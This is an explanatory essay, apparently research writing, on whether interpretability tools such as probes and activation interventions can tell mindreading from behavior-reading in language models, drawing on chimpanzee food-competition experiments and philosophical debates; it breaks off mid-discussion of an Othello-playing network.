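# Whether looking inside an AI system can tell mindreading from behavior-reading

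## The behavior-reading problem and what it means to look inside a network

Mindreading, which many researchers call "theory of mind", means predicting what another agent will do by representing its mental states, such as what it sees, knows or believes. Behavior-reading means predicting the other agent from observable cues alone, such as where its eyes point or whether it was in the room, without representing any mental state. Psychologists have argued over which of the two explains the social skills of animals since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. The argument has lasted because mental states come with outward signs, and an animal that follows the signs will do what a mindreader would do. Rules about cues could therefore also explain any success a mindreader could have. This is the behavior-reading problem, which writers on animals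 usually call the "logical problem".

The problem now extends to artificial neural networks. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, answer many questions about what the characters in a story know, and some models may keep track of what the people testing them know. Researchers can record every number inside a network while it runs, and they can change those numbers to see how the output changes. Nobody has this kind of access to a chimpanzee. Whether it helps depends on why mindreading and behavior-reading were so hard to separate in animals. The best-known case is a series of experiments in which chimpanzees competed for fruit.

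### Competing for hidden food

A dominant chimpanzee takes the food it can see and reach, and a subordinate gets the rest. Hare, Call and colleagues based an experiment on this in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). They put a dominant and a subordinate in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room, where they placed two pieces of food. Sometimes one piece was behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one both animals could see.

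That result concerned what the dominant could see at the moment. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, moved the question into the past: does a subordinate take account of what the dominant saw a minute ago? Two opaque cloth bags stood in the middle cage, closer to the dominant's door than to the subordinate's. An experimenter placed a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one bag, where the dominant could not see it from its own door. The subordinate always watched the hiding through a partly raised door. What varied was the dominant's view, in four conditions:

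- Uninformed: the dominant's door stayed shut while the experimenter hid the fruit.
- Control for uninformed: the dominant's door stood ajar during the hiding.
- Misinformed: the dominant watched the hiding, its door then closed, and the experimenter moved the fruit to the other bag while only the subordinate looked on.
- Control for misinformed: the dominant watched both the hiding and the move.

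In every condition, the experimenters shut the dominant's door before releasing the subordinate and kept it shut until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage. So the subordinate saw the same scene each time it chose: two bags, a piece of fruit and a closed door. It could not base its choice on what the dominant was doing.

Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants. They obtained more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching controls. In each comparison, eight of the nine animals differed in the predicted direction and the ninth scored the same in both conditions. Their performance did not change over four sessions, so they are unlikely to have learned the behavior during the test. In some control trials, subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full thirty seconds allowed, staring at the closed door.

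The switched food was meant to address a simpler explanation. A dominant may look menacing while it watches fruit being hidden behind a bag, and a frightened subordinate may then hang back without considering what the dominant knows. But a misinformed dominant had also watched the first hiding and had every chance to look menacing, and the subordinates went for the fruit anyway. Another version of this explanation is that the dominant's stare marks one particular spot as its own. Against this, Hare and colleagues cited a control from the earlier study, in which only the dominant could see the food. If the dominant's behavior had marked the spot, the subordinate should have approached or avoided it, but it chose at random.

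A second experiment changed the competitor instead of the hiding procedure. The subordinate saw a dominant watch the fruit being hidden. The dominant's door then closed for 90 seconds, and on half the trials the experimenters replaced that dominant with another, which had been out of sight throughout. They briefly raised the door again so that the subordinate could see its competitor. Subordinates got more fruit against the newcomer, and two animals that had not taken part in the first experiment showed the same pattern. So whatever the subordinates remembered was tied to a particular individual.

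In the third experiment, there were two pieces of fruit, and the dominant had seen only one of them being hidden or in its final place, but subordinates showed no preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues blamed the design, because many dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag it chose, which made what they had seen irrelevant. This explanation is reasonable, though it was proposed after the results were known. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what groupmates have and have not seen in the recent past, and that they may do this by "rewinding the tape" and acting as if the competitor were looking at the scene now. They did not claim that chimpanzees understand beliefs that differ from reality.

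### "Present and oriented"

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk thought even the guarded conclusion went too far. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), they proposed that chimpanzees could be clever without being mindreaders. Their chimpanzee sorts what others do into abstract categories, so that pursed lips and bristling hair both count as a threat display. It learns what tends to follow each category and adjusts its own behavior. Such an animal could know that a dominant chimpanzee will probably go after food if it was present and facing the food when the food was put in its current place, and probably won't if it was absent.

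This rule covers the whole first experiment. An uninformed dominant was never oriented toward the food. A misinformed dominant was oriented toward the food in its original place but was behind a closed door when the food was moved. The rule also covers the change of competitor, if the subordinate keeps track of individuals. Povinelli and Vonk call the two dominants Joe and Mary. Joe, unlike Mary, was present and oriented toward the food, so he will probably go for it. Adding that Joe knows where the food is does not improve the prediction.

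The objection also applies to experiments with better controls. A mindreader has to detect seeing or knowing by some outward sign, so any experiment that varies what the dominant knows must also vary an outward sign, or the subordinate would have nothing to go on. A behavior-reader could use the same sign. As Povinelli and Vonk put it, "Control will chase control with no end in sight". Hare and colleagues credited their positive results in the food competition to its natural setting, in which chimpanzees compete with each other instead of begging from humans. Povinelli and Vonk considered a natural setting the least informative one, because evolution and experience are most likely to have supplied a ready-made rule about behavior there.

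Defenders of mindreading usually appeal to simplicity, since one concept of seeing looks more economical than a long list of rules about eyes, doors and barriers. Critics answer that a mindreader needs the behavioral category anyway, because it has no other way to tell that someone has seen something, so the mindreading account includes both the category and a mental state. They accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables, meaning single internal states that many cues feed into and many responses depend on, but ask whether these represent categories of behavior alone or mental states as well. They also grant that positing mental states could help explain some imaginable set of data, but deny that it helps explain the chimpanzee data. In *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind*, Povinelli and Vonk (2004) added that nobody knows which behaviors each kind of system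 can produce, which makes a mindreading system even harder to detect.

### Two chains and an internal variable

The philosopher Marta Halina gives the dispute a compact form. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, writes *s* for an observable situation, *cs* for the cognitive state of the other agent and *b* for what that agent goes on to do. A mindreader relies on the chain

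s → cs → b

The dominant had a clear view of the hiding (*s*), so it knows where the fruit is (*cs*), so it will go there (*b*). A behavior-reader relies on the shorter chain

s → b

The dominant had a clear view of the hiding, so it will go there. To use the longer chain, an animal has to know that *s* leads to *cs* and that *cs* leads to *b*. An animal that knows both can also work out the shorter chain, that *s* leads to *b*, so a single experiment that shows an animal passing from *s* to *b* is consistent with either chain.

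The critics accept that chimpanzees act as if they understand that others can see. Halina reports that Derek Penn and Povinelli wrote in 2009 that nobody had ever doubted this. The critics treat the shorter chain as the null hypothesis, the default that stands until an experiment rejects it, and point out that the experiments cannot reject it. They therefore do not need to show that the shorter chain is more likely on grounds of evolution or learning. Halina thinks the same reasoning would eliminate every theoretical term in science, a reply that is part of a wider dispute over what counts as representing.

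What would an animal need to have inside it to count as a mindreader? Penn and Povinelli gave a definition in 2007, which Halina takes over. A mindreader produces and uses an *ms* variable, an internal variable that carries information about the other agent's cognitive state:

ms = f(cs)

The state *cs* is in the dominant, and *ms* is in the subordinate that is trying to predict the dominant. For *ms* to carry information about *cs*, it has to vary with *cs* in a generally reliable way, so that the rest of the subordinate's mind can use changes in *ms* to infer changes in *cs*. This definition does not require the subordinate to understand that a belief is a belief, or to have any conception of a mind, and Halina notes that some theorists would require more.

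However, the subordinate can only compute *ms* from what it observes, so *ms* will vary with some set of cues at least as closely as it varies with the dominant's state. Within any one experiment, a variable for "has seen the fruit" and a variable for "has had a clear line of gaze to the fruit" vary together.

### A recipe for rival explanations

The philosopher Robert Lurz turned the critics' maneuver into a procedure that anyone can apply to any experiment. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, sets it out in three steps:

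1. State the mindreading hypothesis: animal A expects agent B to do something because B is in a certain mental state, and that state is likely to lead B to do it.
2. Identify the observable facts about B's behavior or surroundings on which A must have based the attribution.
3. Put those facts in the place of the mental state.

The result is the complementary behavior-reading hypothesis. In *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, Roche explains the precise sense of "complementary" with the example of a child who predicts that her dog will run after a bone. She may judge that the dog sees the bone, because its eyes are open and nothing blocks its line of gaze, and expect a dog that sees a bone to chase it. On the complementary hypothesis, she notices the same open eyes and clear line of gaze, and expects a dog in that position to chase the bone. The two accounts differ only in whether she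 uses those observations to judge that the dog sees the bone before she predicts what it will do.

The misinformed condition of the chimpanzee experiment illustrates the recipe. In step 1, the subordinate expects the dominant to stay away from the second bag, or at least not to head straight for it, because the dominant does not know that the fruit is there. Step 2 is to ask how the subordinate could tell that the dominant does not know. It saw that the dominant's door was shut when the fruit went behind the second bag and that the dominant had no line of gaze to that place afterwards. Step 3 replaces the dominant's ignorance with these observable facts. The subordinate now expects the dominant not to head for the second bag because the dominant has had no line of gaze to the fruit in its present place, and dominants in that position seldom head straight for food. The prediction is the same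 as before on every trial.

The controls of Hare and colleagues still ruled out one behavior-reading hypothesis, that the subordinate was intimidated by the dominant's menacing look. A mindreader would use a different cue, so switching the food could distinguish the intimidation hypothesis from mindreading. Lurz accepts that experimenters cannot exclude every conceivable rule about behavior and, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindreading Animals* reports, holds that they need to exclude only the complementary one. That rule is the hard one to exclude because, under the recipe, it relies on the same evidence a mindreader would use.

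### The red bucket and the blue bucket

The critics proposed a solution to the behavior-reading problem. Povinelli had earlier let chimpanzees play with buckets and blindfolds, then offered them a choice of two people to beg from, one with a bucket over her head and one with a bucket on her shoulder. The chimpanzees showed no preference for the person who could see them. But Povinelli and Vonk pointed out that even such a preference would have proved little, since the animals had had plenty of chances to see how others behave with their faces covered.

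They therefore required that the cue revealing the mental state be arbitrary, and that the subject never have watched anyone else behave in connection with it. Adapting a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, they imagined a chimpanzee who puts on two buckets and learns that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. Then, for the first time, she meets two people wearing the buckets and has to decide whom to beg from. If she gestures to the person in blue, Povinelli and Vonk would be highly confident that she represents that person as seeing her.

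The design is clever because it seems to remove the shorter chain. The chimpanzee has no rule that links blue buckets to people who respond, because she has never seen a person in a blue bucket do anything. She has only her own experience of looking out of one. To predict from that experience what someone else will do, she apparently has to reason about whether that person can see.

Yet the recipe may apply here as well, and Buckner reports that Lurz applied it to the bucket test. Such an argument might start with the chimpanzee learning from wearing the buckets that a line of gaze passes through the blue one and stops at the red one. She already knows from ordinary life that people with a clear line of gaze to her tend to respond when she begs. Together these two facts could lead her to beg from the person wearing the blue bucket, and neither is about seeing. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*,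 Andrews likewise argued that its inventors' own criticism defeats the test. Roche adds that an animal might be capable of introspection, the ability to detect its own mental states, without attributing mental states to anyone else. It might use the fact that things go dark for *it* as one more cue to what others will do.

Researchers have since run similar experiments. *Nonhuman Mindreading*, a set of teaching notes on the logical problem, describes a 2015 study by Karg and colleagues in which chimpanzees tried to steal food from a person who would take it away if she saw them coming. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid the person could see through. Both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzees' side when closed, so the chimpanzees could tell them apart only from earlier experience. They favored the box with the opaque lid. The notes caution, however, that an animal might carry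 over from its own experience only a better understanding of lids, and nothing about minds. Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, reported that apes draw on their own experience in a test of false belief, while the title of a later experiment on dogs gives a negative result: *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*. Povinelli has grown more pessimistic about such research, and in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020) he concluded that the field is stuck in intractable conceptual problems that it has largely failed to acknowledge.

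### From chimpanzees to networks

For language models, the problem arises mostly in stories. The standard test is the false-belief task, which developmental psychologists devised for children. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the subject has to say where the character will look. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models such as GPT-4 pass the original version but do not always pass reworded or altered versions. A pass has a simple complementary explanation, since the model could be following a rule to name the place where the object was when the character was last present. A failure is ambiguous too. In one altered version, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is in it. A model may get this wrong because it poorly understands transparent containers, even if it understands belief well.

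*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) explicitly extends the logical problem from animals to language models, and treats whether models and people solve the false-belief task with similar representations as an empirical question. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes matching people's behavior from matching the computation that produces it, and calls for more attention to the computation. Researchers have also tested artificial agents on versions of the food competition. They can also look inside all of these systems. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), interpretability, the study of what goes on within a network, offers evidence about what information the network encodes and how it uses that information.

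Researchers who look inside a neural network find numbers. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies them by weights, combines the results and passes on a new number. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations are the numbers the units produce while the network processes an input, and they change with every input. At each layer of a large language model, each word or piece of a word has a list of activations, which may contain several thousand numbers. This list can be written as a vector **a** and treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A single number in the list may not correspond to anything a person could name.

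A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen label from these activations. Suppose that they turn the chimpanzee experiment into a thousand short stories. In half of them Joe sees the keeper move the fruit, and in the other half he does not. They feed each story to the network, record **a** at some layer after the last word, and attach the label "saw" or "did not see". Then they look for a list of weights **w** and a constant *c* such that

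**w** · **a** + *c*

comes out above zero for the "saw" stories and below zero for the rest. The product **w** · **a** is just a weighted sum of the activations. The test is a fresh batch of stories that played no part in the fitting. If the probe sorts 95 in 100 of those correctly, where guessing would give 50, then the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of story. The network may make no use of that information. The probe is an outside instrument, and the network would give the same answers if nobody had built it.

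An intervention goes further and changes the activations during processing. In steering, researchers add a direction **v** to them,

**a**′ = **a** + α**v**

where the number α sets how hard they push. The direction might be the probe's own **w**, or the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of story. In patching, they run the network on two stories and copy activations from one run into the other. Take a story in which Joe saw the fruit go behind the second bag and a twin in which his door was shut. The network answers "second bag" to the one and "first bag" to the other. Researchers now rerun the twin, overwrite its activations at one layer with those from the first story, and let the computation continue. If the answer changes to "second bag", the copied numbers carried something on which the answer depends. A careful experimenter also repeats the procedure with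 unrelated directions or activations, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can change an answer.

These tools bear directly on Penn and Povinelli's definition. A probe measures whether something inside the network covaries with what Joe has seen, and an intervention tests whether the rest of the network uses it. Researchers studying chimpanzees had to guess both from behavior. But in the thousand stories, Joe sees the move whenever his door is open and misses it whenever his door is shut, so the labels "saw" and "door open" apply to exactly the same stories, and fitting a probe to either label gives the same probe. Behavior doesn't settle whether the network gets from the open door to its answer through a state that stands for what Joe knows or through one that stands only for the door. The question is whether reading and changing the network's activations can settle it.

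## The case that looking inside can settle the question

The mindreading and behavior-reading hypotheses are both claims about how a subject gets from a cue to a prediction. Povinelli and Vonk also locate the disagreement there, since they dispute only what a chimpanzee's intervening variables represent, and they complain that nobody has specified what causal role representations of mental states would play. An experimenter with a chimpanzee sees only the cues it receives and how it behaves. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, found that some 35 years of such experiments had produced nothing resembling a consensus that any animal can ascribe any mental state. With a neural network, researchers can record every activation, change any of them and run the same input again. If the two hypotheses differ about internal structure, researchers ought to be able to tell them apart by inspecting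 the network.

### Where behavior runs out

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, accepts that records of a single response to a stimulus cannot show which internal states, if any, lie between the two. Records of two responses to the same stimulus can be more informative. The stimulus may affect each response separately, or it may affect a single internal state that drives both. If a single state drives both, the responses should tend to occur together, even among trials with the same stimulus.

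*Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016) describes an experiment that Sober designed around this idea. In an earlier study, chimpanzees stealing food from a person preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one in one task, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one in another. Sober would give the same animals both tasks in quick succession. If a single state causes both preferences, a chimpanzee that picks the opaque tunnel should be more likely to pick the quiet trapdoor as well. If it has learned two separate associations, its choice in one task should not predict its choice in the other.

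If a chimpanzee did well on both tasks, that would be real but indirect evidence of a shared representation, because the animal might just have been alert or hungry that morning. A researcher with access to its internal states could look for that representation and switch it off.

### One variable in place of many rules

The psychologist Andrew Whiten made the best-known proposal about what a researcher should look for. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, Whiten accepted that a behaviorist explanation can replace the mentalist one at every level of sophistication. But he argued that the behaviorist explanation becomes less economical as the network of stimuli and responses grows, because one intervening variable can replace many direct connections.

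*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes Whiten's idea that an animal represents a mental state when it groups a variety of causes and effects under a common internal code. Bugnyar and his colleagues considered this the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. Thirst is an easy example of such a grouping. Going without water, eating dry food and swallowing salt all make a rat thirsty, and a thirsty rat drinks more, works harder for water and tolerates a bitter taste in it. Someone who groups these causes and effects under thirst doesn't need a separate rule for how salt affects the rat's tolerance of bitterness.

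Bugnyar and colleagues looked for such a code by observing behavior. Ravens hide food and guard it against thieves. Each bird learned to look through a peephole into the next room, where a person was hiding cheese that the bird could then find. Later the bird had its own food to hide. The windows between the rooms were covered, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played the sounds of another raven. The nine birds finished hiding their food faster, and went back to improve the hiding places less often, than when the peepholes were closed too. They behaved roughly as they did when another raven could watch through an open window, although with nine birds the lack of a significant difference between those two conditions is weak evidence that there was none. An open window and an open peephole look quite different, and hurrying is a different response from staying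 away, so a common code is a natural explanation, but the researchers had to infer it from the birds' behavior.

Researchers can check the same idea's predictions directly in a network. In the story of Joe and the fruit, Joe sees the keeper put the fruit behind the first bag, and the keeper later moves it to the second. Suppose there are six versions in which Joe misses the move: his door is shut, a curtain is drawn, crates stand in the way, he is wearing a blindfold, his back is turned, or his eyes are closed. For each version, the network answers four questions: which bag Joe will walk to, which he will point out to Mary, which he will guard, and whether he will be surprised to find no fruit behind the first bag. Each of the six cues changes all four answers, which makes 24 effects.

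A network could produce them with a separate link from every cue to every answer, and it would then need

6 × 4 = 24 links.

Or all six cues could feed one internal variable, which then drives all four answers. That takes

6 + 4 = 10 links.

The gap widens as the system grows. A seventh cue adds four links to the direct arrangement but only one to the arrangement with a shared variable. With a single question, however, the direct arrangement needs six links and the other needs seven, so the shared variable saves no links. This is one reason experiments that measure a single response reveal so little.

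The two arrangements give identical answers to every question, but disabling parts of them has different effects. Researchers can disable an internal variable by holding it at its average value in every story. If the variable is shared, this should remove all 24 effects, and the network should answer as if it had no information about whether Joe missed the move. Cutting the link from the blindfold to the variable should remove four effects, one for each question. Cutting the link from the variable to the question about surprise should remove six, one for each cue. In a network with 24 separate links, cutting any one of them removes only one effect.

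Researchers can test this further by forcing the variable to a new value. In a story where Joe watched everything, they can set the variable to the value it has when he is blindfolded. All four answers should then change together. The result should be the same whether the researchers copy that value from the blindfold story or from the one with the crates, since both cues set the same variable. Without a shared variable, no single replacement would have this effect.

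A probe can help find the variable, but the choice of training stories matters. If researchers train the probe on all six cues together, it may succeed even in a network with 24 separate links. The probe computes a weighted sum, so it can add up six unrelated signals and produce a "missed the move" signal that the network never computes. It is better to train the probe on the shut door alone and test it on blindfolds and crates. If it succeeds on those, that would suggest the network had already put the cues into a common code.

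Real networks will be messier than this. The variable may be a direction spread across thousands of units that also have other functions, so researchers have to check that disabling it doesn't change unrelated answers, such as where the fruit really is. A network may also store the same information in two places, so disabling one copy might change nothing. Intermediate designs are possible too, for example with one variable for things that block the view and another for what Joe does with his eyes. But experiments on a network can detect all of these differences.

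### Counting parameters and counting links

Unable to look inside, researchers have had to argue about which hypothesis is simpler. Fitzpatrick points out in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* that defenders of mindreading judge simplicity by how unified an explanation is, while critics judge it by how few kinds of representation the explanation needs.

Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, tries to replace these intuitions with a calculation. He models the chimpanzees' food competition in two ways. One model has a separate rule for opaque barriers, for transparent barriers and for whether the dominant was present when the food was hidden. Each rule needs two probabilities, that the subordinate takes the food when the cue is present and when it is absent, which makes six adjustable numbers. The other model has just two numbers, the probability that the subordinate takes the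 food if it believes the dominant did not see it, and the probability if it believes the dominant did. Sober scores each model with the Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical formula:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers. The separate rules can always fit the data at least as well, but they pay a penalty of six instead of two. With natural logarithms, they have to make the data more than e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as probable to come out ahead.

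Unity can therefore measurably improve a model's score. However, the score estimates how well a model will predict new data, and Sober stresses that a model known to be false can sometimes predict better than one known to be true. A good score for the two-number model would not establish that the chimpanzee has the corresponding belief. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, likewise concludes that model selection shows the advantages of intervening variables but does not provide a way to test for them. Sober also has to assume that the physical setup fully determines what the subordinate believes, because he cannot measure the belief separately from the behavior. In the story of Joe, researchers would not need that assumption, because they could measure the variable in every version of the story and count the links that the network uses.

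### Matching the answer and matching the computation

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman apply a similar distinction to language models. A person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by some computation *f*. A language model given the same *A* arrives at *M*′ by a computation *f*′. Behavior-matching means that the model gives the answer a person would give (*M* = *M*′), and computation-matching means that it reaches its answer in the same way (*f* = *f*′).

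They compare this with multiplication. A system that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as one that multiplies, so whether it "can multiply" depends on which kind of matching the questioner means. Their other example is the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its own forehead after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognizes itself. This example supports the case for looking inside, because anyone who read the robot's program would immediately see how it passed.

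Hu, Sosa and Ullman think the distinction between matching people's answers and matching their computation explains much of the disagreement about language models. Researchers who credit the models with theory of mind mostly rely on matching answers, while those who deny it use altered problems to argue that the computation is different, so both could be right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also separate computation-matching from the stronger claim that the computation is like a theory, in which the system has a model of how mental states cause actions and runs it backwards to infer those states. People may instead simulate others using their own decision-making, or infer mental states directly from observable features.

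Telling mindreading from behavior-reading requires finding out whether the network's computation, *f*′, uses an intermediate variable for Joe's mental state. It does not require showing that *f*′ equals the human computation, *f*, since a network might represent what Joe knows but compute it in a way no human brain does. This makes the question easier to answer, because Hu, Sosa and Ullman concede that it is unclear what would make a pattern spread over a network "the same" as a symbolic description of human thought.

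### "Perfect internal access"

Some philosophers think language models are in one respect easier to study psychologically than people, because researchers can look inside them. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) quotes a paper in which Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein admit that behavioral evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans. "However, we have perfect internal access to LLMs", they continue. Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether the models have beliefs and desires of their own. Their reasoning extends easily to beliefs about other agents, at least if having a belief means having an internal state that carries information, has content and affects what the system does.

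David Chalmers (2025) turns the idea into a research program in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes to interpret networks in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. He traces the project to a 1970s debate. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone. David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person, whom he named Karl, and asked how to "solve for the rest". Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, because nobody knows enough about Karl's brain. Chalmers answers that researchers can have near-full knowledge of an AI system's algorithm and can find out what the system would do under other conditions.

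He eventually wants a system for "thought logging", which would take the computational facts about a network and print a running list of its attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log would settle the case of Joe. A mindreader's log would contain an entry like "Judgment: Joe believes that the fruit is behind the first bag". A behavior-reader's log would go from "Judgment: Joe's door was shut during the move" to "Judgment: Joe will walk to the first bag", with no entry about Joe's beliefs in between.

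Chalmers insists that the log must contain whole propositions. A network with active concepts of killing and of humans might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a network with active concepts of Joe, the fruit and knowing might be judging that Joe knows where the fruit is or that he doesn't.

To get from activations to a log, researchers need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, which probes test. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, which interventions test. He thinks combining probes with interventions is stronger than using a probe alone. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers used probes to read off which color of piece was on a given square. They then changed the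 activations to represent a different board, and the network made moves that suited the new board.

Chalmers acknowledges that this is far from a working method. Nobody has anything close to a complete theory of content. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, and "knows" is fairly abstract. Theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. Standard probes can find only propositions that someone thought to look for, and they work better for belief-like states than for goals or probabilities. On many philosophical views, content also depends on a system's surroundings, so a complete record of the inside would not be enough to determine it. Chalmers replies that an interpreter could include facts about the environment, or settle for the part of content that internal states determine.

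His worry about ground truth matters most here. To train a probe, researchers need to know independently whether the proposition is true. In Othello, they can simply look at the board. For "Joe knows that the fruit moved", they take the labels from the story, where they infer what Joe knows from doors, curtains and blindfolds.

### "Knows" or "had a clear line of gaze"

All six cues in Joe's story affect what he knows, but they also all leave him without a clear line of gaze to the fruit during the move. A behavior-reader could therefore also have the arrangement with only ten links. Drawing on Lurz, Andrews makes this point about chimpanzees. An animal can group a barrier, a turned back and a hiding place behind a rock under the single concept of direct line of gaze, without any concept of seeing. Adding sounds would not necessarily rule out behavior-reading. In reply to Sober's experiment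 with tunnels and trapdoors, Andrews suggests that a chimpanzee could group sights and sounds under the concept of detection, and that something can detect without having a mind, as litmus paper detects acid.

Friedman and Duede have a similar worry about probes for truth. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might also separate what experts widely believe from what they don't. They conclude that even perfect internal access may not be enough without also observing the system in many settings.

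Penn and Povinelli, who are critics of animal mindreading, accept a weaker standard in a passage Andrews quotes. They grant that an animal has an *ms* variable if it recodes outwardly different behaviors that result from the same cognitive state as instances of one abstract class. By that standard, finding the shared variable in a network would come close to settling the matter. On a stricter reading of the problem, the variable must also represent the mental state as mental. If researchers disabled the variable and all 24 effects disappeared, they would have ruled out 24 separate rules, but the variable could still stand for either what Joe knows or whether he had a clear line of gaze.

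## The case that the same ambiguity returns inside

Suppose the experiments on Joe's story go as well as possible. Researchers find a single variable that is high whenever Joe has missed the move, and changing it changes all four answers. They name the variable "Joe believes that the fruit is behind the first bag". A skeptic can treat this variable just as the critics of animal research treated the chimpanzees' choices.

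### The recipe applied to an activation

Lurz's three steps apply here with little adjustment. The mindreading hypothesis is now that the variable represents Joe's false belief, and that the network uses it to predict where he will go. The skeptic replaces the belief with the six cues, from the shut door to the closed eyes. On this rival hypothesis, the variable represents that one of the six cues occurred, and the network predicts from this that Joe will walk to the first bag. Both hypotheses fit every measurement equally well, because both predict that the variable is high in the same stories and that disabling it removes the same 24 effects. Lurz, Povinelli and Vonk wrote about animals and did not apply their argument to activations, so this version is an extrapolation. But nothing in the three steps requires the evidence to be behavior.

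The rival behavior-reading explanation has to include every cue that matters. Lurz designed an experiment that he thought no behavior-reader could pass. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a red transparent barrier makes yellow things look orange. The dominant wants yellow bananas and ignores orange fakes. A subordinate that understands how things look to others should take a yellow banana that the dominant can see only through the red barrier, while one that tracks only lines of gaze should leave it alone. Buckner objected that Lurz had left out the color of the barrier. A behavior-reader could class a yellow object behind a red barrier with an orange object in the open, and expect the dominant to react the same way to both. Buckner calls the rival that uses all of the mindreader's evidence the "most challenging" one.

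With a chimpanzee, nobody can be sure that the list of cues is complete. With a language model, a complete list always exists. The text is the model's only input and the weights are fixed, so the text determines every activation. If *x* is the text and *v* is the value of the variable, then

v = g(x)

where *g* is the part of the network's computation that leads up to *v*. Some set of texts makes *v* high. "The variable encodes that the text belongs to this set" is then a true description, even if writing out the set would take millions of clauses. The skeptic will never lack a complementary hypothesis.

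But this description in terms of cues is true of every variable in every deterministic network, including one that an engineer built by hand to represent beliefs. It therefore can't be evidence that a particular network only reads behavior.

Mindreaders and behavior-readers both need to represent the cues, so finding those cues inside the network doesn't favor either hypothesis. Both predict, for example, a direction for "door shut" in an early layer. In the version of the dispute that Andrews examines, the behavior-reader has one intervening variable, for the other animal's behavior, and the mindreader has a second, for its mental state. A later variable that depends on the early ones therefore looks like stronger evidence of mindreading, but the skeptic can interpret it as a more abstract category of situation, like "threat display" in Povinelli and Vonk's chimpanzee example.

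### No cue disappears

Perhaps a network discards the cues as it goes along. If the last layers kept only "Joe doesn't know" and had lost the door, a probe there could not be reading the door. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a general reason to doubt this. They were studying probes for grammar, and measured what a probe could find by mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *T* be the label, *S* the sentence and *R* the network's activations for the sentence. Processing cannot add information about the label, so *I*(*T*; *R*) is at most *I*(*T*; *S*). If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so *I*(*T*; *R*) is also at least *I*(*T*; *S*). Therefore

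I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. In Joe's case, such a probe could recover "door shut", "Joe doesn't know", and the number of times the letter *e* occurs in the story from the last layer.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for the standard language model design. If the starting weights are random, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different activations at the last word, and ordinary training preserves this. Exceptions require a special setup, such as giving two words identical starting vectors. They also ran billions of comparisons on six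 models without finding two prompts that produced the same activations, and wrote a program that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at a single layer.

So information about the shut door is still in the last layer, and being able to recover a label from activations shows very little. Pimentel and colleagues suggest asking how *easily* it can be recovered, though they admit that ease is hard to define. This is why many researchers use only simple probes that compute a weighted sum. The theorems also concern the whole list of activations, while a single direction within that list can have the same value for the blindfold as for the crates. If it does, the network has grouped the two cues together along that direction, which it did not have to do.

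### Black and white, mine and yours

Researchers must choose labels before they can train a probe, and their choice can mislead them. The clearest example is the network trained on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then probed it for the contents of each square, using the labels "black", "white" and "empty". Weighted-sum probes did poorly and more powerful ones did well, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form.

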